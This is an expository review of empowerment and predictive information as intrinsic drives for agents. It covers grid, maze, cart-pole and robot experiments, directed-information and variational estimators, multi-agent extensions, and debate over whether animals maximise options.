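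The simplest world is the open grid, where an agent that senses its exact position can reach 61 cells in five steps, so its five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere. Klyubin and colleagues then added a box, in four versions:

| | Box can't move | Agent can push the box |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor leaves out the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Sensor includes the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

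A fixed box lowers empowerment slightly because it blocks the agent's way. An agent next to the box can't enter the box's cell. It also can't reach the two farthest cells in the straight line behind the box, because walking around the box takes two extra steps. The 58 cells it can still reach give 5.86 bits.

A movable box instead raises the agent's empowerment, provided the agent can sense it. The agent can still reach only the same 61 cells, but different routes to a cell may leave the box in different places. Close to the box, the agent can produce about 221 distinguishable outcomes, or 7.79 bits. If the sensor doesn't detect the box, the agent's pushes have the same effects on the world, but its empowerment returns to 5.93 bits everywhere.

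Klyubin and colleagues conclude that a sensor for a fixed box is useless. This is true of their maps because they computed each one for a known box position. An agent that didn't know where the box was could gain from finding out, since the box changes where some of the agent's actions lead. In the AIBO experiment, the robot gains from knowing about an object it can't move.

They also mapped a maze of 10 by 10 cells with walls between some of them. Empowerment is again the logarithm of the number of cells within reach:

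| Horizon | Empowerment | Cells within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.00 to 2.32 bits | 2 to 5 |
| 2 steps | 1.58 to 3.70 bits | 3 to 13 |
| 5 steps | 3.46 to 5.52 bits | 11 to 46 |
| 10 steps | 4.50 to 6.41 bits | about 23 to 85 |

Ten-step empowerment tended to be high where the average walking distance to all other cells was low. That average depends on the whole maze, while an agent can work out its empowerment from only the part within ten steps. In this maze, though, that part can be large, since the best-placed agent can reach about 85 of the 100 cells.

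Empowerment depends heavily on the horizon. Salge and colleagues point out that with a horizon of one step, an agent in a small room whose walls are one step away has the same empowerment as an agent in an open field. If the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach every cell from every other, empowerment is 6.64 bits everywhere and gives no reason to prefer one place to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods". An agent also can't detect anything beyond its horizon, such as a cliff or a useful tool.

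Salge and colleagues describe a 2008 follow-up in which Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv found a similar link between empowerment and centrality in box-pushing worlds and random networks. The link did not hold where the box was out of reach, and in 2013 nobody knew in general when it would hold. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) have since proved a version of it for empowerment with closed-loop actions, in which highly empowered states lie at the centre of large reachable regions. They also show that high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a later task when the number of states is finite and the possible rewards are evenly spread, but that this guarantee can fail with continuous states or uneven rewards.

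The box and maze experiments only mapped empowerment, and no agent tried to increase its own. An agent that always moved to the adjacent maze cell with the highest empowerment would stop at the first local peak, even if another were higher. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that empowerment, unlike average distance, could account for a predator by treating all of a dead agent's actions as having the same result. Their maze had no predator, so they didn't test this.

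### Evolving sensors and actuators

An agent can also gain empowerment through a better body. Klyubin and colleagues tested this on an infinite grid with a signal source at the centre, much like the one in their memory experiments. The agent had the usual five actions. Its sensor sampled the signal at up to 20 fixed positions around it, all within a square of 21 by 21 cells. Each reading identified only the position with the strongest signal.

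They bred these sensors with the same kind of artificial evolution as the memory controllers, using mutations that added or removed sampling points. A sensor's fitness was the agent's four-step empowerment from a given starting cell, minus 0.001 bits for each sampling point. They ran the search at least ten times for each starting cell and kept the best results.

In a companion experiment, they fixed the sensor and let the actions evolve. The sensor had 16 states and gave a rough bearing to the source. The agent could have up to ten actions, each a jump of at most four cells horizontally and four vertically. The best results were:

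| Starting cell, relative to the source | With evolved sensor | With evolved actions |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4.32 bits | 4.00 bits |
| (10, 0) | 4.32 bits | 4.00 bits |
| (10, 10) | 3.91 bits | 4.00 bits |
| (20, 0) | 3.25 bits | 2.81 bits |
| (20, 10) | 2.86 bits | 2.81 bits |
| (20, 20) | 2.81 bits | 2.81 bits |

The sensors that evolved for the two starting cells nearest the source reached 4.32 bits, the most a sensor with 20 states can carry. Their sampling points formed a cluster that covered the source. Suppose the agent starts ten cells east of the source. The sampling point ten cells west of the agent then lies on the source and gives the strongest signal. If the agent moves one cell north, the point just south of that one lies on the source instead. Each point in the cluster can therefore identify one of the agent's possible final cells, and 20 points can identify 20 of the 41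 cells within four steps.

Far from the source, the sampling points formed an arc, which indicates only the direction to the source. Four short steps can't change that direction much, so empowerment was lower there.

Klyubin and colleagues later repeated the experiment for a series of starting cells up to 20 cells east of the source. Clusters had the highest empowerment up to a distance of 11 cells, and arcs did from about 12. Arcs also appeared in the populations at shorter distances, but with lower empowerment than the clusters. Klyubin and colleagues compare the switch to a phase transition and stress that they didn't design it into the model.

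They did, however, set the size of the square, which probably determined where the switch happened. The square extends only ten cells from the agent, so if the agent starts much farther than that from the source, no sampling point can lie on the source unless the agent first walks towards it. A larger square would probably have kept clusters competitive at greater distances.

The evolved actions varied much more than the evolved sensors. Repeated searches found different sets of actions with exactly the same empowerment. Near the source, four actions were enough to produce all 16 sensor readings after four steps. Twenty cells away, the best agents had only two or three actions. Longer jumps raised empowerment to the maximum of 4 bits at all six starting cells, so the short jumps had caused the lower values.

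Klyubin and colleagues attribute the difference to what the agent can choose. It can combine almost any set of actions into useful sequences, which makes up for a poor set. It has no such freedom with its sensor, which has to suit the signal the environment provides. They expect real actuators to vary less, because muscles and motors use energy and have mechanical limits, which the model leaves out.

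This explanation is plausible, but part of the difference may come from how easily each experiment could reach its maximum. Ten actions allow 10,000 four-step sequences, while the fixed sensor had only 16 readings, so it is unsurprising that many sets of actions reached the maximum. The sensors that reached their own maximum, at (0, 0) and (10, 0), also varied from run to run, while those at the other four starting cells fell short and came out almost the same every time.

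The experiments show that empowerment can guide the design of a body when experimenters use it as the fitness function. They are not evidence that natural selection increases empowerment. Salge and colleagues suggest a better test of that idea: evolve agents for some other goal and see whether their empowerment also rises.

### Balancing a pole

Balancing a pole on a cart is a standard test in control theory. A metre-long pole is hinged to the top of a cart, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. Normally the designer specifies this goal. Klyubin and colleagues had the controller seek empowerment instead.

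The agent had two actions, a push of 10 newtons in either direction. Its horizon of ten steps lasted less than a second and allowed 1,024 sequences of pushes. The sensor reported only the final angle of the pole, sorted into 101 equal bins. Small differences in the starting state can matter a lot in this system, so the experimenters calculated each value from 625 closely spaced starting states.

If the pole starts at rest, empowerment is highest when it is upright. Beyond a critical angle, the pole falls whatever the agent does, and empowerment is 0. The controller followed the greedy rule, always choosing the push that led to higher empowerment. It balanced the pole, although it looked only eleven steps ahead and was not given the goal of keeping the pole up.

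Some states in which the pole leans to one side but is swinging back quickly score up to 0.07 bits higher than the upright state, because slightly more final angles are within reach. An experimenter can start the system in one of these states, but the agent can't get there by its own pushes in a sustained run. Klyubin and colleagues found that these states persisted when they varied the parameters of the cart and pole, but disappeared when they removed the cart and turned the pole directly at its base.

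The balancing is striking because the formula contains nothing about poles, but the experimenters supplied a great deal. They gave the agent the exact equations of motion, so it had nothing to learn. The bins were also essential. Jung and colleagues point out that in a simulation with continuous states and no noise, empowerment is at its maximum in every state if every action has a different result. With a perfectly precise angle sensor, nearly all of the 1,024 sequences would have been distinguishable, and empowerment would have been about 10 bits for almost any pole that had not fallen.

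Bins can also create false differences. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with a sensor that rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 its moves can produce two different readings, but at 1.0 only one, so it seems to have more control at 1.5 although the line is the same everywhere.

Balancing also happens to be what most people would want from a pole on a cart. Klyubin and colleagues mention a different goal, letting the pole fall to the right, which an agent that seeks empowerment will avoid. They argue that an upright pole is still the better place to start, because an agent can easily let it fall but can't raise it again. This is a good argument for keeping options open while the goal is unknown, but once the goal is to have the pole on the right, the greedy rule picks the wrong actions.

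Maximizing empowerment doesn't always lead to standing upright. In a later model of a pendulum with a motor, Salge and colleagues found that changing the motor's power and the length of a time step could make the same kind of controller swing the pendulum back and forth or leave it hanging at the bottom. With a strong motor, the pendulum can reach all the relevant states from the bottom, so balancing it upright adds less empowerment.

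### The AIBO and the book

In the simulations, the experimenters could return the agent to the same state and try a different action. They couldn't do this with a real robot, so they had the AIBO tilt its head at random 1,000 times and recorded the infrared distance reading after each tilt. After every 200 tilts, they placed a book in front of the robot, left it there for 100 tilts and then took it away.

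The book changes which reading follows a given tilt, so knowing whether the book is there can raise empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues tested whether the robot could get this information from its own data. They used a context automaton with two states. Its next state depended on its present state, the latest tilt and the latest reading, but it received no direct information about the book. They then used an evolutionary search to look for the automaton whose state, used as context, gave the highest empowerment.

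A context has to be independent of the action, but in a short recording the automaton's state may correlate with the next tilt by chance. Klyubin and colleagues therefore subtracted the mutual information between the state and the tilt from each automaton's score.

They repeated the analysis with every combination of 2 to 15 bins for the tilts and 2 to 15 for the readings:

| Context | Empowerment across all choices of bins |
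|---|---|
| None | 0.52 to 2.03 bits |
| Whether the book is there | 0.61 to 2.15 bits |
| State of the best automaton | 0.56 to 2.15 bits |

The ranges overlap because the number of bins affects the values far more than the book does, so the useful comparison is between contexts with the same bins. Where knowing about the book raised empowerment significantly, the best automata generally achieved nearly the same increase. Klyubin and colleagues conclude that these automata had reconstructed the presence of the book, and describe this as a rudimentary kind of meaning.

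The small amount of data is one reason for caution. With 15 bins each for tilts and readings, there are 225 combinations, or 450 once the context divides them in two, so 1,000 tilts provide only about two examples of each. Data this sparse tends to inflate estimates of mutual information, and dividing it by context makes this worse. The experimenters also evolved and scored the automata on the same recording, so an automaton could score well by fitting chance patterns in it. But chance alone probably doesn't explain the result, because the automata's gains tracked the gains from knowing about the book.

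The experimenters also made the book easy to find. It was the only thing they changed in the robot's surroundings, it was either present or absent, and the automaton had exactly two states. In a busier room, the same search would favour whatever most changed how a head tilt affected the distance reading, even if it was irrelevant to everything else the robot did.

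## Feedback, continuous worlds and learned models

Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for agents that fix all their actions in advance, in worlds with a modest number of states and known rules. Later work relaxed each of these conditions, changing the definition a little each time.

### Correcting on the way

A robot has a button that controls a lamp, and it acts over two steps. At the first step the button does nothing, and a power surge leaves the lamp on or off with equal probability. At the second step the button toggles the lamp. If the robot must decide in advance whether to press, its open-loop empowerment is 0, because toggling a random state gives another random state. If it looks at the lamp before deciding, it can choose whether the lamp ends on or off, so its empowerment is 1 bit.

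Knowing the lamp's state at the start would not help, because the surge comes later. Capdepuy likewise distinguishes context, which an agent has before it begins to act, from feedback, which arrives while it acts.

Feedback also makes mutual information unreliable as a measure of influence. In an example from Belikov, a dealer draws cards one at a time and stacks them on a table, while a robot waves left for red and right for black. After ten cards, anyone can work out every wave from the stack, so the waves and the stack share 10 bits of mutual information, even though the waving did not affect the cards.

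Capdepuy's solution was directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990. With the first reading as context, it is

I(A→S) = Σ I(A₁,…,Aₙ; Sₙ₊₁ | S₁,…,Sₙ)

where the sum runs over the steps n. Each term is the number of bits that the actions so far add to the prediction of the next reading, beyond what the earlier readings already provide, much as in transfer entropy. In the card game every term is 0, because a robot that has seen the cards needs no record of its waves to know what is in the stack. Directed information never exceeds the mutual information between the two sequences, and equals it when there is no feedback.

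Closed-loop empowerment is the maximum of directed information over all policies. A policy gives the probabilities of the next action based on what the agent has sensed and done. Feedback doesn't always raise empowerment. If each reading depends only on the latest action, as at the light-sensitive door, the capacity per step is the same with or without feedback. In the lamp example, even open-loop empowerment rises to 1 bit if the received signal includes both readings, because the robot can detect its own influence from the change between them. But without feedback, it still can't choose how the lamp ends up.

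Capdepuy gave the definition but ran his experiments without feedback. In 2016, Karol Gregor, Danilo Jimenez Rezende and Daan Wierstra instead treated a complete closed-loop policy as the transmitted signal, and asked how well the outcome reveals which policy the agent followed. Later learning methods use the same approach. For the lamp, "end with it on" and "end with it off" are two such policies, and the final reading always shows which one the agent followed, which again gives 1 bit.

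### Influence in the other direction

Directed information can also be measured from observations to actions. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses it to measure how much an agent's observations can influence its actions. The paper defines an agent's plasticity as the maximum directed information from its observations to its actions over a given set of environments. Empowerment is the corresponding maximum from actions to observations, over a set of agents.

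In this framework, an agent turns histories into actions, and an environment turns histories into observations. Swapping actions and observations turns one into the other, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. Abel and colleagues also extend directed information to any window of time. They condition on what happened before the window because an earlier event could affect both an action and an observation inside it, making it look as if one had influenced the other.

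For a given agent and environment, the two directions add up to the mutual information between the whole sequence of actions and the whole sequence of observations. All 10 bits in the card game therefore run from the cards to the robot. Abel and colleagues use this conservation law to prove that plasticity and empowerment can be in tension. The corridor robot at the light-sensitive door gives a simple case, here in bits per step over a long run:

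| How often the robot breaks its rule | From readings to lamp | From lamp to readings |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0.47 | 0 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 1 time in 2 | 0 | 0.53 |

When a robot always follows its rule, its readings determine what it does, so its lamp adds nothing to what the readings already predict. A robot that breaks the rule half the time acts at random, regardless of its readings, but sends as much information as the door can carry.

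In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) looked for policies that maximise the information flow from states to actions. They prove that at least one optimal policy for this objective is always deterministic. In a world with two states and two actions, their method produced a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. In a larger world, the agent could enter a room where it moved freely or one where every action sent it to a random cell. It headed for the random room, where it had no control but each new position could determine its next action.

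The first experiment gives 0 bits because of the agent's policy, not the capacity of the world. One of the two states still offers control, but the agent's fixed rule sends no information through it. The same distinction affects Abel and colleagues' suggestion that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above 0. If the maximum for empowerment covers only the controller in use, an ordinary thermostat fails this test, because its readings determine its actions. It passes only if the maximum also covers other controllers that the same device could run.

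### Continuous states

In the pole-balancing experiment, bins limited the precision of the sensor. Jung and colleagues replaced the bins with noise. Each action sequence then leads to a cloud of possible states, and two sequences count as different to the extent that their clouds don't overlap.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs only one change. To find how far a sequence's results differ from the average, it draws random points from the sequence's cloud (200 in these experiments) and averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probability densities at those points, instead of summing over states.

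Jung and colleagues tested the method on three simulated machines, always choosing the action that led to the highest empowerment. The first was a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. Looking three actions ahead, the controller swung the pendulum back and forth until it was upright, then kept it there. Its movements were close to those of a controller that had computed the fastest way to reach the upright position. The second, a bicycle, stayed up from a wide range of starting positions. From one position it fell because of sampling error, which a larger sample corrected.

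The third machine had two links and hung from a bar like a gymnast, able to bend only at the hips. The controller brought it into a handstand and held it there, but with considerable help from the experimenters. Two of the controller's three actions were full pushes, one in each direction, which are too coarse for balancing. The third came from a standard controller they had designed for the handstand position.

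They also set the noise and the horizon separately for each machine by trial and error. With too little noise, empowerment is near its maximum everywhere, and with too much, the actions become indistinguishable. Because they chose the shortest horizon that produced the desired effect, the experiments show that suitable settings exist, but not that an agent could find them without knowing what it was supposed to do.

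In a second version, the agent must learn the dynamics as it goes. It uses Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. To look several steps ahead, it feeds its best guess for one step into the next and ignores the uncertainty in that guess. This tends to make the clouds of predicted outcomes too small, so they overlap less and the agent may overestimate its control. Jung and colleagues expected the error to be negligible over their short horizons. They also raised the scores of actions with uncertain results to encourage the agent to try them.

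### Small actions as a linear channel

Sampling still requires a list of every action sequence. In 2024, Stas Tiomkin, Ilya Nemenman, Daniel Polani and Naftali Tishby avoided the list with an approximation that Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, describe and extend. It starts from the path the system would take if the agent did nothing, and calculates how much a small change in each action would shift the final state. These sensitivities form a matrix F. If a is the whole sequence of actions as a list of numbers, the sensed change is approximately

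s = F a + noise

where the noise follows a normal distribution. The actions follow one too, and their total variance, or power, can't exceed a budget P.

A standard matrix operation, the singular value decomposition, splits this channel into separate modes. Each mode is a pattern of actions that shifts the final state in one direction of its own. If mode i has gain gᵢ and receives power pᵢ, and the noise has variance 1, then

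E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + gᵢ² pᵢ), over all ways of dividing P among the modes

The best way to divide the total power P among the modes is called water-filling. It works like pouring an amount of water P into a tank whose floor has height 1/gᵢ² at mode i. The depth of the water above each part of the floor is the power for that mode.

Suppose the gains are 2 and 0.5 and the power is 1. The floor heights are 0.25 and 4. One unit of water over the lower part raises the level to 1.25, well short of the higher part, so the first mode gets everything. Empowerment is ½ log₂(1 + 4), or about 1.16 bits. Splitting the power equally would give only 0.88 bits. The second mode receives power only when the budget exceeds 3.75:

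| Power budget | To the first mode | To the second mode | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.16 bits |
| 3.75 | 3.75 | 0 | 2.00 bits |
| 10 | 6.875 | 3.125 | 2.83 bits |

The calculation no longer grows exponentially with the horizon, but the result now depends on the noise level and the limit on action size, both of which the researcher sets. An agent with 125 action sequences can never have more than 6.97 bits of empowerment, but here empowerment has no upper limit. Belikov points out that it can become infinite as the noise shrinks, and that a learning agent can raise it by making its actions larger. Values are therefore comparable only when the noise level and the limit on action size are the same. The approximation also holds only near the path the system takes by itself, so it can miss a wall or a ledge that only a large movement would reach.

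### Several agents

When several agents share a world, each agent's actions interfere with what the others can do. Capdepuy had already studied pairs of agents whose actions enter the same channel, and found that coordinating them can raise empowerment in some channels. Shah and colleagues use each agent's own future state as its receiver and treat the other agents' actions as noise. If another agent's actions add interference with variance 1 to the unit noise above, the first mode's 1.16 bits fall to 0.79.

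The interference depends on how the other agents distribute their power, which in turn depends on the first agent. The method therefore recalculates the water-filling for one agent at a time, holding the others fixed, until no agent's distribution changes. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own distribution.

Shah and colleagues first simulated two motorised pendulums with an elastic tendon between their tips. Each sensed only its own angle and acted to raise its own empowerment. When one motor was much stronger, its pendulum usually rose and stayed up while the tendon held the other back. With similar motors, both could rise together, though each then generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. In another version, one pendulum acted to increase the empowerment of the other, which could then stand up even with a motor too weak to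 raise it otherwise.

They then simulated a flock of 125 agents that tend to align with their neighbours. With this tendency alone, the flock soon moved in one direction, and each agent lost most of its control over its own heading. When every agent also steered to raise its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

This result does not show that empowerment breaks up flocks in general, because the agents sensed only their own heading. Shah and colleagues contrast it with earlier work by Henry Charlesworth and Matthew Turner, whose agents tried to keep as many different views of their neighbours within reach as possible and formed cohesive, aligned flocks. The two models also differ in other ways, but what an agent senses matters a great deal. Shah and colleagues' agents also chose each action as if all the others would do nothing, which is seldom true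 of real neighbours.

### Guessing the action from its result

An agent without a model of the world can still estimate how much its actions affect the world by training a neural network to guess which action it took. If the network can identify the action from the situations before and after it, the action had a detectable effect. In 2015, Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Jimenez Rezende developed this idea into a way to estimate empowerment for sequences of actions.

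In a state s, let the agent draw its action A from a distribution p(a|s), and let S′ be the next state. The mutual information between them is

I(A;S′|s) = H(A|s) − H(A|S′,s)

The first term is easy, since the agent knows how it chooses. The second requires p(a|s′,s), the true probability of each action given its result, which the agent doesn't know. Let q(a|s′,s) be the network's guess. On average, a wrong distribution assigns a lower log-probability to what actually happened than the true one does, and the shortfall is the relative entropy between the two. Replacing p by q can therefore only lower the result:

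I(A;S′|s) ≥ average of [log₂ q(a|s′,s) − log₂ p(a|s)]

The right-hand side is a variational lower bound. Training the network to predict more accurately raises the bound, and so does choosing a better distribution of actions.

At the light-sensitive door, a robot lights its lamp by coin flips, and a network predicts the lamp's state from the next reading. The network should be 90 per cent confident, which gives the full 0.53 bits. The estimate falls to 0.36 bits if the network is only 70 per cent confident, and to 0.32 bits if it is overconfident, at 99 per cent. A low estimate may therefore reflect a poor network rather than a lack of control.

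Belikov notes that guessing which actions caused a change is usually easier than predicting the next state, because far fewer actions could explain a given change than there are states that could come next. Feedback complicates the second term inside the brackets. If the agent chooses each action in response to what it has just seen, the probability of the whole action sequence is hard to compute. One shortcut is to add up the log-probabilities of the separate choices. This correctly gives the card-copying robot no credit for its waves, but the result is no longer a mutual information and can be negative. For example, if the dealer removes the card after showing it, the robot scores −1 bit for a wave that left no trace.

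### Potential and effective empowerment

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, name two quantities that the learning literature often conflates. Potential empowerment is the capacity. Effective empowerment, which Belikov calls on-policy empowerment, is the mutual information that a particular way of acting achieves.

Many papers on learning call the second quantity "empowerment", though they don't maximise over action distributions. Lucas and Precup's result of 0 bits is an example. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) has an assistant try to increase a discounted sum of mutual information terms for a human user. When an objective consists of such terms, the reader has to check which action distribution they were computed with.

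In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of pre-training an agent. One agent learned the action distribution that achieves capacity in each state, and the other learned to move to states with high capacity. The researchers then trained both to reach particular goals in a small grid world, using REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. Both learned faster than an agent that started from scratch, and the one that had sought high capacity learned fastest.

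Most of their experiments used a discounted empowerment, which adds up the values for all horizons and gives longer ones less weight. This avoids choosing a single horizon. With a horizon of 32 steps, empowerment was almost the same everywhere in their grid. Pre-training helped less when the horizon was too short or too long. The choice of discount factor made little difference.

The benefit was largest for the simplest learning algorithms and smaller for DQN, which learns the value of each action. PPO, a more advanced and widely used algorithm, showed no clear improvement. Schneider and colleagues suggest that empowerment steadies learning in a way that better algorithms already do without it. Part of the benefit may arise simply because they averaged the basic algorithms' results over every possible goal cell, and an agent that has learned to go to well-connected places starts closer to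 most goals. They also calculated empowerment exactly, which is feasible on a small grid but not in a large world.

### Scaling up with skills

Ji and colleagues estimate potential empowerment in much larger worlds by having the agent learn skills. A skill is a closed-loop policy with a label z, and the agent can carry out any of them from a given state s₀. Potential empowerment is then the most information that the label can send to a later state S₊:

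E(s₀) = max I(Z;S₊|s₀), over all sets of skills

The later state comes from a random time, with nearer times more likely, so there is again no fixed horizon.

Their method, SEE, trains two policies. The first carries out the skills. A network predicts a skill's label from the starting state and a later one, and the policy receives a reward when the prediction is good, which makes the skills more distinct. As with single actions, the network's success gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and therefore on the potential empowerment of s₀. The second policy uses this estimate as its reward, so it learns to reach states from which the skills can achieve more. In each training episode, the second policy acts first, and then the agent carries out a random skill from the state it has reached.

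A four-legged robot was placed in a simulated arena with a ball. When the later state included the robot's whole body and the ball, the robot went to the middle and stayed there. When the later state included only the ball's position, the robot went to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. A gripper whose measure covered only three cubes moved close to the cubes. Two earlier methods, one of them Mohamed and Jimenez Rezende's, did not do this reliably.

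The largest test was Crafter, a simplified relative of Minecraft with 17 actions and observations of 1,345 numbers each. After a billion steps without any reward from the game, the agent reached 7 or 8 of Crafter's 22 achievements per episode. The best earlier method of exploring without external rewards reached about 5.5. The agent collected materials, made tools and fought off enemies, and early in training it built shelters out of plants and crafting tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to craft.

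In Crafter, the researchers chose to measure influence only over the agent's inventory, because including health would have credited a skill for making the agent ill. An agent rewarded for having distinguishable items to collect and use up has a fairly direct reason to gather materials and make tools, so this behaviour comes partly from the choice of inventory and partly from empowerment.

The estimate also rose steadily during training, but that alone doesn't show that the agent was reaching better states. The estimate can rise because the skills improve, even if the agent stays where it is and its true capacity is unchanged. In continuous worlds, the network can even learn to read labels from tiny movements, which gives a high estimate without meaningful behaviour. Ji and colleagues saw this with the four-legged robot, so they also judged the policies by separate measures, such as the distance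 to the ball and the number of achievements.

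## Empowerment and predictive information as drives for behaviour

The Crafter agent made tools because its designers had built it to seek empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues more boldly suggested that animals might have a similar drive by nature. Their argument has four premises. First, survival gives an animal feedback too rarely to guide its behaviour. Second, when the next goal is unknown, a state with more options is usually better. Third, an option is useful to an animal only if the animal can sense its effects. Fourth, channel capacity measures how many such options the animal has. All four premises are plausible, but each has a weak point.

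### The case for keeping options open

A single wrong action can kill an animal before it learns much from the mistake, and even a whole population can try only a small fraction of the possible behaviours. A quantity that an animal could evaluate immediately, in any situation, would therefore be useful. Salge and colleagues point out that animals already rely on such proxies for survival. For example, a burned animal feels pain and pulls away without working out how fire affects its life expectancy.

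But pain, hunger and thirst are all specific drives. Rare feedback about survival is a reason for an animal to have some stand-in for it, but not a reason for that stand-in to be empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues reply that a general drive could guide an animal where evolution has not yet produced a specific one, and that specific drives may have evolved from it. They add that many familiar measures of success already track options. More sugar gives a bacterium more time to reach promising places, higher rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and money gives a person more of almost everything. These examples show that useful things tend to bring options, but not that a bacterium pursues options rather than sugar.

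For the second premise, Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would rather own one, even with no bottle to open, and they would decide this without imagining their whole lives with and without it. They value being prepared. Players of the board game Othello use a similar rule of thumb when they prefer positions that leave them more moves.

If an agent's next goal is equally likely to be any of N places, and it can reach k of them in time, its chance of success is k/N. In a deterministic world its empowerment is log₂ k, so starting points with more empowerment also give a better chance of success. This can fail when some goals are more likely than others. Suppose an animal will need water half the time, and otherwise one of ten other places, each equally often. From a crossroads it can reach eight of the ten but no water, which gives it 3 bits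 of empowerment and a 40 per cent chance of success. From a hollow it can reach the waterhole and one other place, which gives it only 1 bit of empowerment but a 55 per cent chance of success.

Other goals require an agent to give up options, such as making the pole fall to the right. Upright may still be the best starting position, but Salge and colleagues concede that an agent maximising empowerment won't seek a goal state where empowerment is low. With a longer horizon, the agent will pursue some of these goals. A predator loses time and energy in a chase, which lowers its empowerment in the short term, but a meal prolongs its life and so raises its empowerment in the long term. Klyubin and colleagues therefore hold that, with a long enough horizon, maximising empowerment also explains why self-sustaining organisms pursue specific targets.

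This reply makes the theory hard to test, because the horizon is its main free setting. If defenders may lengthen the horizon whenever an animal gives up options, very little behaviour could count against the theory. No choice of horizon explains the Pacific salmon, which swims upriver, spawns and dies. Natural selection favours the journey even though the salmon's empowerment is 0 once it dies.

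The third premise lets an agent evaluate its own empowerment, but it also makes the result depend on the chosen sensor, as well as on the chosen actions and horizon. For animals, Klyubin and colleagues plausibly answer that evolution makes the choice. Processing information uses energy, so a sense that brings no advantage tends to deteriorate over generations. Salge and colleagues give the example of fish that live in permanent darkness and have little use for good eyes. An animal's senses and muscles would then already reflect which disturbances mattered to its ancestors. For robots, the result still depends on a designer's choices. A designer who makes the sensor cover only a ball has more or less decided that the robot will play with the ball.

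Capacity, the fourth premise, has one clear advantage over novelty. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) describes how agents that seek novelty or information can get stuck in front of a noisy television, because random noise is always new. An agent that seeks empowerment ignores the noise, since none of its actions change it. But if the agent has a remote control with 500 channels, the television gives it almost 9 bits of empowerment, while a lever that controls whether it eats gives it 1. Over a long horizon the agent has a reason to eat, because if it starved it would lose control of the television too. Among the places with enough food, though, it would still pick the one with the remote control.

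Empowerment is also a poor guide to exploration. *From Curiosity to Competence* argues that agents built to maximise control often treat their model of the world as fixed and neglect how exploration could change it. Salge and colleagues accept much of this. They present empowerment as a complement to curiosity, because an agent that has high empowerment but knows little about its surroundings has no reason to learn more.

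### A strong form and a weak form

In its strong form, the principle holds that organisms actually measure their empowerment and maximise it. Klyubin and colleagues think this unlikely and propose a weak form, in which evolution produces organisms that behave approximately as if they did so, perhaps through ordinary drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain. Salge and colleagues take the same position on biology, but note that an artificial agent can certainly compute empowerment. They also say the work so far doesn't settle the matter.

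The weak form avoids the question of how a bacterium could run the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, but it is harder to test. A dead or stuck animal has low empowerment, so any animal that is good at staying alive and mobile will appear to seek empowerment. We can distinguish the two explanations only in cases where empowerment and reproductive success favour different behaviour. The salmon is one such case, and empowerment predicts its behaviour incorrectly.

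### Varied but predictable

The main rival from information theory is predictive information, the mutual information between the past and the future of a process. Here the process is the agent's stream of sensor readings. Nobody can record an entire past and future, so robot experiments generally use two successive readings:

I(Sₜ;Sₜ₊₁) = H(Sₜ₊₁) − H(Sₜ₊₁|Sₜ)

Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, describe the first term as the diversity of what comes next and the second as its unpredictability. For a robot that senses only its wheel speed, which has four possible values, both terms are 0 if it stands still. If its speed is random, each term is 2 bits and they cancel. If it runs through the four speeds in a fixed order, the diversity is 2 bits and the unpredictability is 0, so the predictive information is 2 bits, the maximum. An agent that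 maximises this quantity has to keep changing what it senses, but in a way that is predictable from its present reading.

Zahedi and colleagues turned this into a learning rule and tested it on simulated two-wheeled robots, each 10 centimetres across, in an empty arena of eight metres by eight. The robots moved alone or in hinged chains of three or five. The experiments used either one controller per robot or one per wheel. Each controller sensed the actual speed of its wheel or wheels and set the desired speed, with four levels for each. The controllers could communicate only through the pull of one robot on the next.

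Each controller started by choosing its actions at random. As it moved, it counted how often each reading occurred and how often each reading followed each combination of previous reading and action. It used these counts to estimate its predictive information, then shifted its action probabilities slightly to raise the estimate. A run lasted a million updates, or nearly 28 simulated hours.

Predictive information rose in all six set-ups. To compare them, the researchers recalculated it for each robot from the recorded speeds of both wheels, using 30 levels per wheel:

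| Robots in the chain | One controller per robot | One controller per wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 bits | 4.01 bits |
| 3 | 1.59 bits | 2.25 bits |
| 5 | 1.70 bits | 2.39 bits |

They measured exploration separately by dividing the floor into 400 patches and calculating the entropy of the middle robot's position. Every set-up eventually covered the arena. The chain of five robots with ten controllers was the fastest, followed by the chain of three with six. The set-ups with one controller per robot did worst.

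The long chains explored well because they seldom turned back. In the chain of three, each wheel's controller kept its current direction about 60 per cent of the time. But the chain moves only if most of its robots pull the same way, so a reversal needs about four controllers to switch at once. If they switch independently, the chance of that is 0.4⁴, or roughly one in 40, compared with two in five for a single controller.

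Single robots had the most predictive information, but the chains explored best, so a higher value doesn't mean better exploration when the bodies differ. Zahedi and colleagues warn that specific changes in behaviour can't be inferred from a rise in predictive information.

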